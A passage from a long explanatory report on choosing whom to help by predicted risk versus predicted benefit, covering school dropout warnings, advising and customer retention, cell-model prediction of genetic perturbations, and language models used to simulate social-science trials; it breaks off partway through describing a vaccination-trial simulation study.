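A cancer centre that offers radiotherapy only to patients with a good predicted outcome is using a risk model to allocate treatment. Schools, employment offices and companies also use predicted risk to decide whom to help, but they usually choose the people most likely to drop out, stay unemployed or cancel a subscription. If an organization can't help everyone and wants to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, it needs to know whose outcome the help would change, which a risk ranking doesn't show.

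### A hundred places

Suppose a school district has 100 places on a tutoring programme and a risk model that has correctly sorted 300 pupils into three groups of 100:

| Group | Dropout without tutoring | Dropout with tutoring | Dropouts prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Middle | 30% | 15% | 15 |
| Low risk | 5% | 4% | 1 |

Tutoring the high-risk group prevents two dropouts, while tutoring the middle group prevents 15. The high-risk pupils may have problems that tutoring does not address, such as illness or a need to earn money, while many in the middle group may only have fallen behind in mathematics. The model's risk estimates are already exactly right, so greater accuracy would not improve the choice. As in the radiotherapy example, checking the forecasts afterwards would even favour the worse policy, because the forecasts stay accurate only if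 the tutoring goes to pupils it barely helps.

In both policies, Y = 1 means that a pupil drops out, and x is what the school knows about the pupil. Each policy has its own cut-off t, set so that the number of pupils above it equals the number of places.

Targeting by risk: help if P(Y=1 | x, do(no help)) > t

Targeting by effect: help if P(Y=1 | x, do(no help)) − P(Y=1 | x, do(help)) > t

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) states both rules in equivalent notation. With a fixed number of places, targeting by effect gives the best average outcome if the organization knows the effects. Targeting by risk uses only the first of the two probabilities compared to get the effect. Liu and colleagues add that most organizations do not estimate even that one. These organizations instead use P(Y=1 | x) from past records, which can make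 people who usually get effective help look safer than they are, as with asthma in the pneumonia data.

Choosing people by risk and choosing them by expected benefit sometimes give the same result. If tutoring cut every pupil's risk of dropping out by a quarter, the pupils at highest risk would gain the most, so both rules would choose them. If it cut everyone's risk by the same number of percentage points, it wouldn't matter which pupils were chosen. The rules disagree when help works best for people at moderate risk, or when its effect depends on something unrelated to risk. Even then, nobody can gain more than their original risk, so a pupil with a 5% chance of dropping out can gain at most five percentage points. A risk model can therefore help rule out people with little to gain, even if it can't identify who would gain most.

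### Wisconsin's early warning system

Early warning systems, which estimate each pupil's risk of dropping out, spread quickly through American schools after 2007. In a federal survey, 52% of respondents had one by the 2014–15 school year. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. Each year, DEWS estimates the chance that each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time, using more than 40 variables such as test scores, family income and school size. It labels about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. The department recommends, but does not require, that schools attend to the high-risk pupils first.

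Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the eighth-grade predictions with the outcomes of about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. The AUC was 0.80, respectable for a forecast made more than four years ahead.

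However, the scores were too pessimistic for almost everyone, and more so for White pupils, which skewed the ranking. Among pupils whose true graduation rate was 80%, White pupils had a predicted chance of graduating of about 35%, and other pupils about 60%. A school that worked down the list would therefore have reached White pupils before others who were equally likely to drop out.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the labels had helped anyone graduate. High-risk pupils were less likely to graduate to begin with, so comparing them with the rest would not answer this. The researchers instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. DEWS labels a pupil high risk if the score plus a margin of error is below 0.785. The margin is nearly always about 0.03, so the cut-off is a score of roughly 0.755. Pupils who score 0.754 and 0.756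 are almost identical, but only the first is labelled high risk. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the likely cause is the label and whatever the school did in response to it.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Effect on graduation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | 4.8 (−2.0 to 11.6) |

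An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But the data are also compatible with no effect, even though the analysis covered only districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Randomized trials of other early warning systems have been similarly inconclusive. In a 2014 trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence was slightly less common after a year in the schools with a system, but suspensions and low grades were not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

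The Wisconsin estimates also apply only to pupils near a cut-off. Those near the high-risk cut-off have the lowest predicted risk of anyone who gets that label, so the estimates do not show whether pupils at much greater risk gain more or less from being labelled high-risk. The district would need to know this to choose between the two targeting rules.

### Individual scores or whole schools

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether schools need individual scores. They trained two models on data from about 160,000 pupils and tested them on about 40,000 others. One model used all the available information. The other used only facts about a pupil's school and district, such as its size, budget and average test scores, so it gave pupils the same score if those facts were the same.

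The model that used individual information was better at finding future dropouts. Of the 11% of pupils it rated most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of the 11% chosen by the school-level model. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this advantage makes no difference once schools act on the predictions. Suppose a programme adds five percentage points to the graduation chances of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. Each list has about 4,400 pupils, so the programme produces about 220 extra graduates whichever list the schools use.

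Targeting whole schools also allows remedies that cannot be given to one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes and better buildings. Five of Wisconsin's 500 or more high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for schools and districts offer a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". But they miss struggling pupils in successful schools. About 10% of the test pupils had less than a 90% predicted chance of graduating but were not on the school-level list. The method also works as well as it does because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income and race, and the researchers caution against assuming the same of places like New York City.

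Their argument depends on the programme helping everyone about equally, apart from those almost sure to graduate anyway. Perdomo and colleagues point out that all early warning systems that choose pupils by risk rely on a similar assumption. They found no clear sign that the effect of a label differed between groups of pupils, but with so few pupils near the cut-offs, they could easily have missed a difference.

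If the effects do differ, either list could be a poor choice. The pupils on the school-level list had better attendance (91% against 88%) and higher test scores than those on the individual list, so they were closer to graduating. The researchers think these pupils might respond better to help. In that case, helping the pupils on the school-level list would prevent more dropouts, even though the model that produced it is less accurate.

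### Advising at eleven universities

A list of whom to help does little good if the help does not work. Ithaka S+R's *Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)* describes a randomized trial of intensive, data-driven advising for 10,499 low-income and first-generation students at 11 US universities. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS)*, Georgia State University had developed the programme, which gave each student a dedicated adviser for three years to help with academic choices and draw up a plan for graduating on time.

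Liu and colleagues cite the trial as a success for data-driven advising, because after six years the graduation rate at Georgia State was seven percentage points higher among students assigned to the programme, a statistically significant difference. However, Ithaka S+R's *Findings from MAAPS* reports that across all 11 universities the programme had no significant effect on graduation or persistence (whether students stayed enrolled). Among first-generation students, persistence was two percentage points lower in the advised group.

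The Georgia State figure comes from a secondary analysis. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about a 24% chance of at least one of 11 universities showing a significant improvement by the usual 5% standard. But Georgia State was the only university to run the programme for the full six years, and it had the most experience with it. The advising may therefore work when a university keeps it up for long enough, but the trial does not establish this.

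The trial also doesn't compare ways of choosing students, because it assigned advisers at random. Its results do fit what Perdomo and colleagues concluded in Wisconsin. Finding the pupils who needed help was comparatively easy there, and they thought the main obstacle was a shortage of programmes that reliably work.

### Customers who are about to leave

Companies that sell subscriptions have a similar problem with "churn", the loss of existing customers. *In Pursuit of Enhanced Customer Retention Management* (Ascarza, Neslin and colleagues, 2017) found that researchers had put most of their effort into predicting who would leave, and much less into deciding whom to contact. The paper questions whether the customers at highest risk are always the best ones to approach. Some may be so fed up with the company that no offer would keep them, and others may be leaving for reasons the company cannot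 influence, as when a gym member moves abroad.

An offer can also drive away customers who would otherwise have stayed. Its net effect on a group of customers is:

reduction in churn = risk × (share of leavers it keeps) − (1 − risk) × (share of stayers it drives away)

In a tournament of churn models that Ascarza and colleagues describe, about 2% of all customers left, and the tenth with the highest predicted risk left at about twice that rate, or 4%. If an offer to this group kept a quarter of those who would have left, churn in the group would fall by one percentage point. That gain would disappear if the offer also drove away slightly more than 1% of the 96% who would have stayed.

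*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* reports a large field experiment in which a company encouraged some of its customers to switch to the plan that would cost them least. Over the next three months, 10% of these customers left, compared with 6% of those who received no recommendation. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that many customers stay out of habit, and that a message about their plan prompts them to reconsider whether they want the service at all.

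In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to compare targeting customers by their risk of leaving with targeting them by their response to an offer. A mobile phone company in the Middle East sent text messages offering extra credit to customers who topped up their accounts. A membership organization in North America added a gift to its renewal letter. Both offers went to randomly chosen customers. Ascarza used the results to model how the effect of the offer varied with customers' characteristics and past behaviour (American Marketing Association, *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*). The model was a version of random forests adapted to estimate treatment effects.

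Grewal (2019), in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"*, notes that the comparison between the two rules was a simulation, but the experiments give it a sound basis. Because the offers went out at random, any group selected by earlier characteristics contains some customers who received the offer and some who didn't. Comparing their churn rates shows what a campaign aimed at that group would have achieved. Churn was between 4.1 and 8.7 percentage points lower when the simulated campaigns targeted customers by response to the offer instead of by risk. In some cases, targeting those most likely to leave increased churn.

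If the customers at highest risk had also been the most responsive, the two rules would have chosen the same people and produced equal results. Gaps this large mean the lists must have differed considerably.

*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) reports a more recent randomized experiment with retention messages. The company had been contacting every customer with a retention score below 0.391. A new rule based on estimated effects contacted fewer people, yet its retention rate was 2.35% higher in relative terms (for example, about 82% instead of 80%). Customers with very low retention scores responded badly to the messages, perhaps because the messages felt intrusive.

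Companies are well placed to target customers by how much an intervention would help, because they can send a message to thousands of randomly chosen customers and count the cancellations a month later. A school that tests a programme on eighth-graders has to wait more than four years to see who graduates, and by then the programme may have changed.

### When risk is a reasonable guide

One practical reason to target by risk is that risk is much easier to estimate than the effect of an intervention. Suppose the district in the first example tests its tutoring on 400 high-risk pupils and 400 from the middle group, and tutors a random half of each. If the true effects are 2 points for the high-risk pupils and 15 for the middle group, the trial would estimate the 13-point difference with a margin of error of almost 13 points either way. About half of such trials would not clearly show which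 group gains more. By contrast, with 400 untutored pupils in each group, the district could estimate the 30-point gap in risk to within seven points. Most programmes also have smaller effects than this one, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many pupils.

There are also moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, accept that doing so reflects a widely held commitment to protecting the worst-off, but they want organizations to make this choice openly instead of adopting it by accident along with a piece of software. In the example, to justify giving the places to the high-risk group, the district would have to value preventing a dropout there more than seven and a half times as much as preventing one in the middle group. A place on a programme that barely works is also a poor way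 to help someone in great need. Raji and colleagues suggest that such a result may be a reason to design more intensive help for the worst-off.

Risk targeting also works well when risk and benefit go together, but how often they do is an empirical question. Liu and colleagues discuss several cases:

- US states use a model to pick out unemployed people who are likely to exhaust their benefits, and require them to attend job-search services and training. The economist Dan Black and colleagues found in 2003 that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much people gained from the services, although their model predicted better than those of other states.
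- In Cook County, Illinois, a scoring system recommended supervision for riskier defendants awaiting trial. Supervision did seem to prevent slightly more missed court dates among these defendants. But the estimated effects also differed by race, and were larger on average for White non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic ones.
- In Los Angeles, researchers predict who is about to become homeless so that the county can offer them a substantial cash payment. If the payment prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who would otherwise lose their home, a forecast is enough to decide who should get it, much as with the umbrella.

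In the Cook County case, effect targeting raises its own fairness questions, because a judge who followed the estimated effects would assign supervision differently by race. Liu and colleagues say their analysis is not enough to settle what the county should do. They also mention attempts to combine targeting by risk with targeting by effect, such as when choosing which students to remind about unfinished financial aid applications.

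### Objections to the whole approach

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case against using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on the results, which they call "predictive optimization". They examine eight applications in detail and argue that such systems tend to fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, efficiency and fairness. They object, among other things, that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision, that the outcome in the data often differs from the one that matters, and that many social outcomes are hard to predict. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

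All four also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Liu, in which they are less critical and consider what would happen without the model. An office with no risk score still has to choose whom to help. It may use fixed categories, the order in which people applied, or a caseworker's impression, none of which estimates who would benefit most either. A risk model could therefore be worse than targeting by effect and still be better than the method it replaces, but somebody has to test whether it is.

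Even good estimates of benefit do not help if staff ignore them. In a large Swiss trial that Stefanie Behncke and colleagues published in 2009, randomly chosen caseworkers at employment offices were shown which programme a statistical model expected to help each jobseeker most. Liu and colleagues report that the caseworkers largely ignored these recommendations. Few jobseekers' programmes would therefore have changed, so the trial was only a weak test of the recommendations themselves.

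Raji and colleagues also point to recent research in which offering help to more people improves outcomes more than better prediction does. In the school example, doubling the places to 200 would let the district tutor both the high-risk and the middle group. That would prevent 17 dropouts, two more than the best possible use of the original 100 places. Whether preventing two more dropouts is worth the cost of another 100 places depends on the district's budget and priorities, and the district can decide only if it knows how tutoring affects each group.

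## Models of cells asked to predict the effect of genetic changes

Schools and companies usually test a few interventions at a time, but cell biologists can change thousands of genes in a single experiment. Cells also don't form expectations about the experimenter's policy, so the problem Lucas described does not arise. Cell biology is therefore a good place to test whether a model trained mostly on observations can predict the effects of interventions.

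### Undisturbed cells and altered cells

When a gene is active, the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies for thousands of genes in each of many cells. Several groups have trained large neural networks, called foundation models, on counts from millions of mostly undisturbed cells. Roughly, the networks learn to predict some of a cell's counts from the others.

A network trained on data from undisturbed cells can learn that genes A and B tend to be active together. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that these data alone are not enough to determine whether silencing A would change B, because a third gene might drive both.

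A method called Perturb-seq supplies the missing experiments. Researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to silence or activate different genes in different cells, and then sequence the cells. Chance largely determines which cell receives which change, so the experiment resembles a randomized trial with hundreds or thousands of treatments. But in every dataset they used for *TxPert*, Wenkel, Tu and colleagues found that some changes were more common in some experimental batches than in others, so they compared altered cells with unaltered ones from the same batch.

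### Adding two effects together

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. The developers of scGPT and scFoundation had said these models could predict the effects of genetic changes. The other three foundation models had different purposes, so the researchers added a linear step to convert their internal summaries of a cell into gene activity levels.

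The first test used data from an experiment on a line of leukaemia cells. Researchers had activated 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes, and measured the expression of 19,264 genes each time. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models further on all 100 single activations and 62 of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They did this for five random splits of the pairs.

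They compared the models with two very simple rules. One always predicts no change from untreated cells. The other adds the two separate effects:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y(A) is the average reading of each gene when A alone is activated, on a logarithmic scale. The rule never uses data on pairs. In the invented example below, each step of 1 means a doubling:

| Gene measured | Control | A activated | B activated | Additive prediction | Observed with both |
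|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Second | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Third | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4.2 |

The researchers measured error as the distance between the predicted and observed readings, the square root of Σ(ŷ − y)², over the 1,000 genes most active in untreated cells. For the three genes in the table, the additive rule's error is 1.3 and the no-change rule's is 2.8.

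In the real data, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The result was the same when the researchers used other sets of genes or measured correlation instead of distance. The training data included both single activations, so the models had all the numbers the additive rule needs.

The additive rule is hard to beat because most genes respond additively. Across the 124 pairs, 5,035 of 124,000 readings, or about 4%, clearly departed from the rule. But these departures, called genetic interactions, are a large part of why researchers activate two genes at once, and the additive rule cannot predict any of them. A more complex model ought to have an advantage in predicting them.

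None of the models found interactions better than the no-change rule. That rule can find some because its prediction differs most from the additive one where the separate effects are large. In the table, the difference is greatest for the third gene, where the two activations together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Interactions of this "buffering" kind were the most common, and the models mostly predicted this kind too. They rarely predicted that two activations would reinforce each other, and it was even rarer for such a prediction to be correct. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT made the same prediction whichever genes had been activated.

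### Genes never changed in training

GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation are also meant to predict the effect of altering a gene that was never altered in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested this with three gene-silencing datasets. They left out scFoundation because it needed genes that most of these data lacked, and CPA because it was not designed for the task.

This time one baseline predicted the average result of all the silencing experiments in the training data. The other was a linear model:

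Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y contains the readings, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each silenced gene, and b contains the average of each row. G summarizes each measured gene in ten numbers, and P does the same for each silenced gene. The model learns only W, which converts a silenced gene's summary into changes in the measured genes. To predict the effect of silencing a new gene, the researchers put its summary into P.

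None of the deep-learning models consistently beat either baseline. The researchers then took the gene summaries that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from undisturbed cells and used them as G in the linear model. The resulting model beat the average, but it did not consistently beat the linear model whose gene summaries came from the training data.

Taking P from silencing experiments in a different cell line consistently beat every other approach. The predictions were best for genes whose activity was similar in the two lines. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep learning-based predictions of gene perturbation effects*, suggests that the foundation models did poorly partly because their pretraining data were observational.

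The comparison supports this explanation but does not rule out others. The winning model had data on the effects of silencing the same gene in other cells, which makes prediction much easier than it is for a gene that nobody has silenced. The deep-learning models had also trained on interventions before the test, but what they learned from some interventions carried over poorly to others. A complete lack of experimental data therefore cannot explain their failure.

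The benchmark covers only four datasets from two cell lines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, and others have reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep-learning models. *Systema* finds that CPA, GEARS and scGPT perform about as well as simple averages on ten datasets.

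Earlier papers had reported better results partly because they used weaker comparisons. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for example, compares GEARS on unseen genes with CPA, a no-change rule and a model based on an inferred gene network, but not with the average effect. The linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every unseen gene.

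### Whether the error measures hide real skill

Mejia, Miller and colleagues argue in *Diversity by Design* (2025) that common error measures give good scores to models that predict the average effect. One popular measure is the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed changes from untreated cells. Many genetic changes have similar effects, so a model can score well on this measure by predicting the average. Wenkel and colleagues found that altered cells tend to show general stress, with less activity in genes for cell division and more in genes for breaking down and recycling material.

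Suppose this shared response accounts for 80% of the variation across genes in each experiment. A model that always predicts the shared response would have a correlation of √0.8, or about 0.89, with the observed changes, even though its predictions would be the same whichever gene was silenced.

Ordinary squared error has a different weakness. Most genes barely respond to a given change, so small random errors in thousands of unaffected genes can outweigh large errors in the few that respond. Mejia and colleagues showed this by splitting the cells from each experiment in half and using one half to predict the other. In one large silencing dataset, each half contained only 32 cells, so its readings were noisy. Its predictions scored worse than the average of all experiments, even though they should have been close to the best possible.

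Their remedy is to give each gene i a weight wᵢ that reflects how distinctive its response to that particular change is:

weighted error = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

They also retrained GEARS to minimize this error. Its median weighted R² on pairs of activated genes rose from −0.068 to 0.555. On this measure, a perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the average scores zero or less. The improvement was smaller on genes never silenced in training, where the retrained model beat always predicting the average only among the 5% of experiments with the most affected genes.

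This is good evidence that the usual way of training and scoring had held GEARS back. It is a weaker answer to the result on pairs, because the additive rule's predictions vary from pair to pair, and Mejia and colleagues did not compare the retrained model with that rule. *PerturBench* (2024) criticizes several benchmarks, including an earlier version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, for using only squared error. The published version of their benchmark also reports correlations, errors on the most affected genes and success at finding interactions.

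Every choice of which genes to score has drawbacks. Noise can dominate a score based on all genes, while a score based on the most affected ones cannot penalize a model for predicting changes that don't occur, according to workshop slides published by EMBL (2025), the laboratory where Huber works. The choice of test data also matters. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, found that guessing each gene's most common response was 62 to 80% accurate on curated benchmarks but far less accurate on the full data.

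A model can also be good at one task and bad at another. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes a model, trained on simulated cells, that scored 0.962 for keeping the effects of different genetic changes distinct, yet had a larger error over all genes than predicting the average did. Such a model could help a biologist decide which genes to test first, but would be a poor guide to how strongly other genes will respond. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use, and leaves open whether foundation models help.

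### Models that beat the baselines

Some newer models do better than simple averages. Wenkel and colleagues' model, TxPert, beat the average on unseen genes in all four cell lines they tested, and beat the additive rule on pairs. In two of the cell lines, its predictions correlated with the results about as well as two halves of the same experiment correlated with each other, although it was further behind at distinguishing one genetic change from another.

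TxPert uses networks that record which genes are related. Its accuracy fell steadily as researchers randomly rewired one of these networks. Two of the networks came from large screens in which the company Recursion altered genes and recorded the results. TxPert therefore had experimental information about genes missing from its main training data.

Progress is less clear in open competition. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, asked entrants to predict the effects of silencing genes in human embryonic stem cells. More than 300 teams submitted final entries. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, models did not yet beat simple baselines consistently, and almost all had a larger average error than the baseline. The scoring did not penalize this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scoring measures. The winners combined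 deep learning with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene had responded in the training experiments.

The next contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that entrants received data only on undisturbed cells from six cell lines and had to predict how silencing particular genes would affect them. They could also train on any other data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the leading teams started from the measured effects of silencing the same genes in other cells, then adjusted them. Public data from two other cell lines already covered 298 of the 300 genes in the final test.

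The sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.44, while the runner-up scored 0.33. Illumina (2026) credits its Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of genetic changes in more than 200 cell lines. The runner-up was a team of two independent researchers who combined 222 public datasets and used no foundation model. The third-placed team used a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but corrected its output with existing silencing experiments.

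The leading models still missed much of what makes each cell line different. When the same gene was silenced in different lines, the similarity between responses was 0.55 in the measurements but 0.77 to 0.89 in the predictions. The models also predicted too many changes. Experiments typically detected changes in 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500.

A few experiments in the new cells can help with the first problem. In *How Far Can Linear Go?*, Sharma and Zelezniak (2026) start from the average effect of silencing a gene in other cell lines and use a linear model to correct it for the new one. The correction needs as few as ten silencing experiments in the new line. With more measurements, their main linear model outperforms existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge.

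The broadest success so far came in December 2026 from Google DeepMind and its partners. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, CellGemma, on 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 interventions, including drugs and immune signals as well as genetic changes. The models in the test on pairs had trained on 162 interventions from that experiment. CellGemma predicts how each response differs from the average response, so repeating the average would not improve its predictions. Across 32 tests on conditions held out from training, it recovered 49% of the signal that was recoverable despite experimental noise. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best earlier model of similar breadth recovered 31%.

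The researchers also used CellGemma to look for compounds that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can recognize and attack. They screened 15,000 compounds with the model and tested promising ones in the laboratory, using only interventions that were absent from its data. Some compounds raised GPNMB on the cells' surface and helped the immune cells kill them, but the effects varied between cell lines.

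## Language models used to simulate trials

CellGemma predicts how cells will respond to an intervention, and some social scientists hope to make similar predictions about people. They use language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer requests. If the predictions were good enough, a government could compare several policies before trying any on the public.

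The usual method imitates a randomized trial. The researcher writes a profile, for example of a conservative, college-educated American man aged 39, and tells the model to answer questions as that person. In the simulated treatment group, the prompt also contains the intervention, such as a message about climate change. After doing this for many profiles, the researcher subtracts the control group's average answer from the treatment group's and interprets the difference as the treatment effect.

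The researcher decides which prompts contain the intervention, so the simulated people's characteristics cannot influence who receives it. This rules out the usual kind of confounding. But Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* that the estimated effect can still be wrong if the simulated sample differs from the real population, or if the model responds to the intervention differently from a real person with the same profile.

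### An encouraging early test

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) tested the method by using OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The experiments included 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasts.

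Memorization of published results does not seem to explain this, because the correlation remained high for studies that appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was lower in a later test on 15 "megastudies", very large experiments that compare many treatments at once, but about as high as for pooled expert forecasts. The simulations also systematically overestimated effect sizes.

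A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still exaggerate them. Suppose that three messages raise vaccination by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a model predicts 5, 10 and 15. The correlation is 1. If a campaign is worth its cost only when it adds at least four points, someone relying on the predictions would send all three messages, even though none is worth sending.

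### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Researchers who simulate a trial usually don't know the real effect, so they can't compare it with the simulated one. They can still check whether the simulated answers resemble real people's answers, a property called statistical realism. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether realistic simulations also give accurate effects.

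Li and Ji used three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, to simulate the participants in a climate experiment. The original experimenters had randomly assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or to one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to future generations. They then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action. The measure of action was a task through which participants could get up to eight trees planted.

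On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' answers differed from the real person's by 24.3 to 26.1 points on average. That error was only 7% larger than that of two regressions fitted to human answers, which were off by 23.0 and 23.7 points. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, 2.1 times the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4 points.

The regressions learned from people's recorded answers, but this advantage barely showed in the individual errors. A researcher who checked only those errors would have thought the two approaches about equally good. Some of the regressions' remaining error may also come from noise in the real results. With 62 countries and 12 groups, each comparison within a country uses about 80 people per group. If answers typically vary by 25 points around their average, chance shifts each measured effect by about four points.

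Li and Ji then tried to improve the simulations by choosing the prompt that produced answers closest to those of 5,093 people in the control group. For all three models, the best prompt included the real answers of six similar people from the same country and experimental group. This prompt cut individual errors to between 22.8 and 25.0 points, but it increased the error in treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error in the treatment effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

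Another prompt told the model to work out the person's values and beliefs before answering. This reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall. Individual-level errors did not improve consistently, so someone choosing a prompt for its realism would probably not have picked this one.

How accurately the simulations predicted individuals was also a poor guide to how accurately they predicted effects. Across countries, the correlation between the two errors was only 0.10. Two further climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27, showed no consistent relationship either.

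The models seem to have particular trouble predicting behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change and tree planting were only weakly correlated (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's simulations the correlation was 0.39, rising to 0.75 with the prompt about values and beliefs. The model apparently predicted what people would do largely from what they would think. Yet the prompt that produced the strongest correlation also gave the most accurate effects overall, so the inflated correlation can explain only part of the error. Li and Ji also reversed the persuasive message in some interventions. The simulated effects on attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but those on tree planting changed erratically.

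Realism is hard to achieve. Smith (2026) reports in the Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. Training on past experiments can help. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. In studies excluded from the training data, the best model's predictions were 36% more closely aligned with the distribution of people's answers. This figure also measures realism, so it does not show how much the estimates of treatment effects improved.

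### How little a missed effect changes the score

Simple arithmetic shows why a model can score well on individuals and still miss an effect. Suppose that a person has a true probability q of getting vaccinated, and the model predicts q + d. The person gets vaccinated with probability q, which gives a squared error of (1 − q − d)², and otherwise the squared error is (q + d)². The expected Brier score is therefore:

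q(1 − q − d)² + (1 − q)(q + d)² = q(1 − q) + d²

The first term on the right is the unavoidable uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when q is one half. The second is the penalty for a prediction that is wrong by d. If an intervention raises vaccination by five percentage points and the model predicts no effect, d is 0.05 for each treated person and the penalty is 0.0025, or 1% of the first term's maximum. Averaged over a trial in which half the participants are untreated, the penalty is about 0.00125.

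A model that uses people's attitudes to cut the background error by 15% can improve its Brier score by up to 0.0375, fifteen times the penalty for missing the effect among treated people. Choosing between models by Brier score therefore mostly rewards predicting who would get vaccinated anyway.

In the causal world and the coin world, no amount of held-out data could separate the two explanations. Data from a randomized trial do contain the effect, but an error in forecasting it changes the Brier score only slightly. If half of the treated people get vaccinated, it takes about 1,500 treated people for the difference in Brier score between a correct forecast of 50% and a forecast of 45% to exceed the usual margin of error.

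Checking each group's average answer can mislead too, because the error in an effect is the difference between two other errors:

error in effect = error in treated group's rate − error in control group's rate

If a model overestimates vaccination rates by 15 points in both the treated and untreated groups, the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect is exactly right. A model that is three points too high for treated people and three points too low for untreated people predicts the rates much more accurately, but it overestimates the effect by six points.

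### Vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden

Much of the early evidence came from surveys, but in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials in which COVID-19 vaccinations were measured from official records. In rural Ghana, 3,075 people in 234 villages watched a video that was a placebo, gave a health message, or offered about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated. In Sweden, 8,286 adults were in a control group or one of five treatment groups, one of which was offered about $24.

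The researchers tested GPT-4o, from 2024, and four models with downloadable weights: two sizes of OLMo 2 and two of Qwen3. They used GPT-4o only as released. They tested the other four as released and after three kinds of further training:

- on a collection of 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys
- on a pilot, a random 20% of the trial being simulated
- on the collection first and then on the pilot

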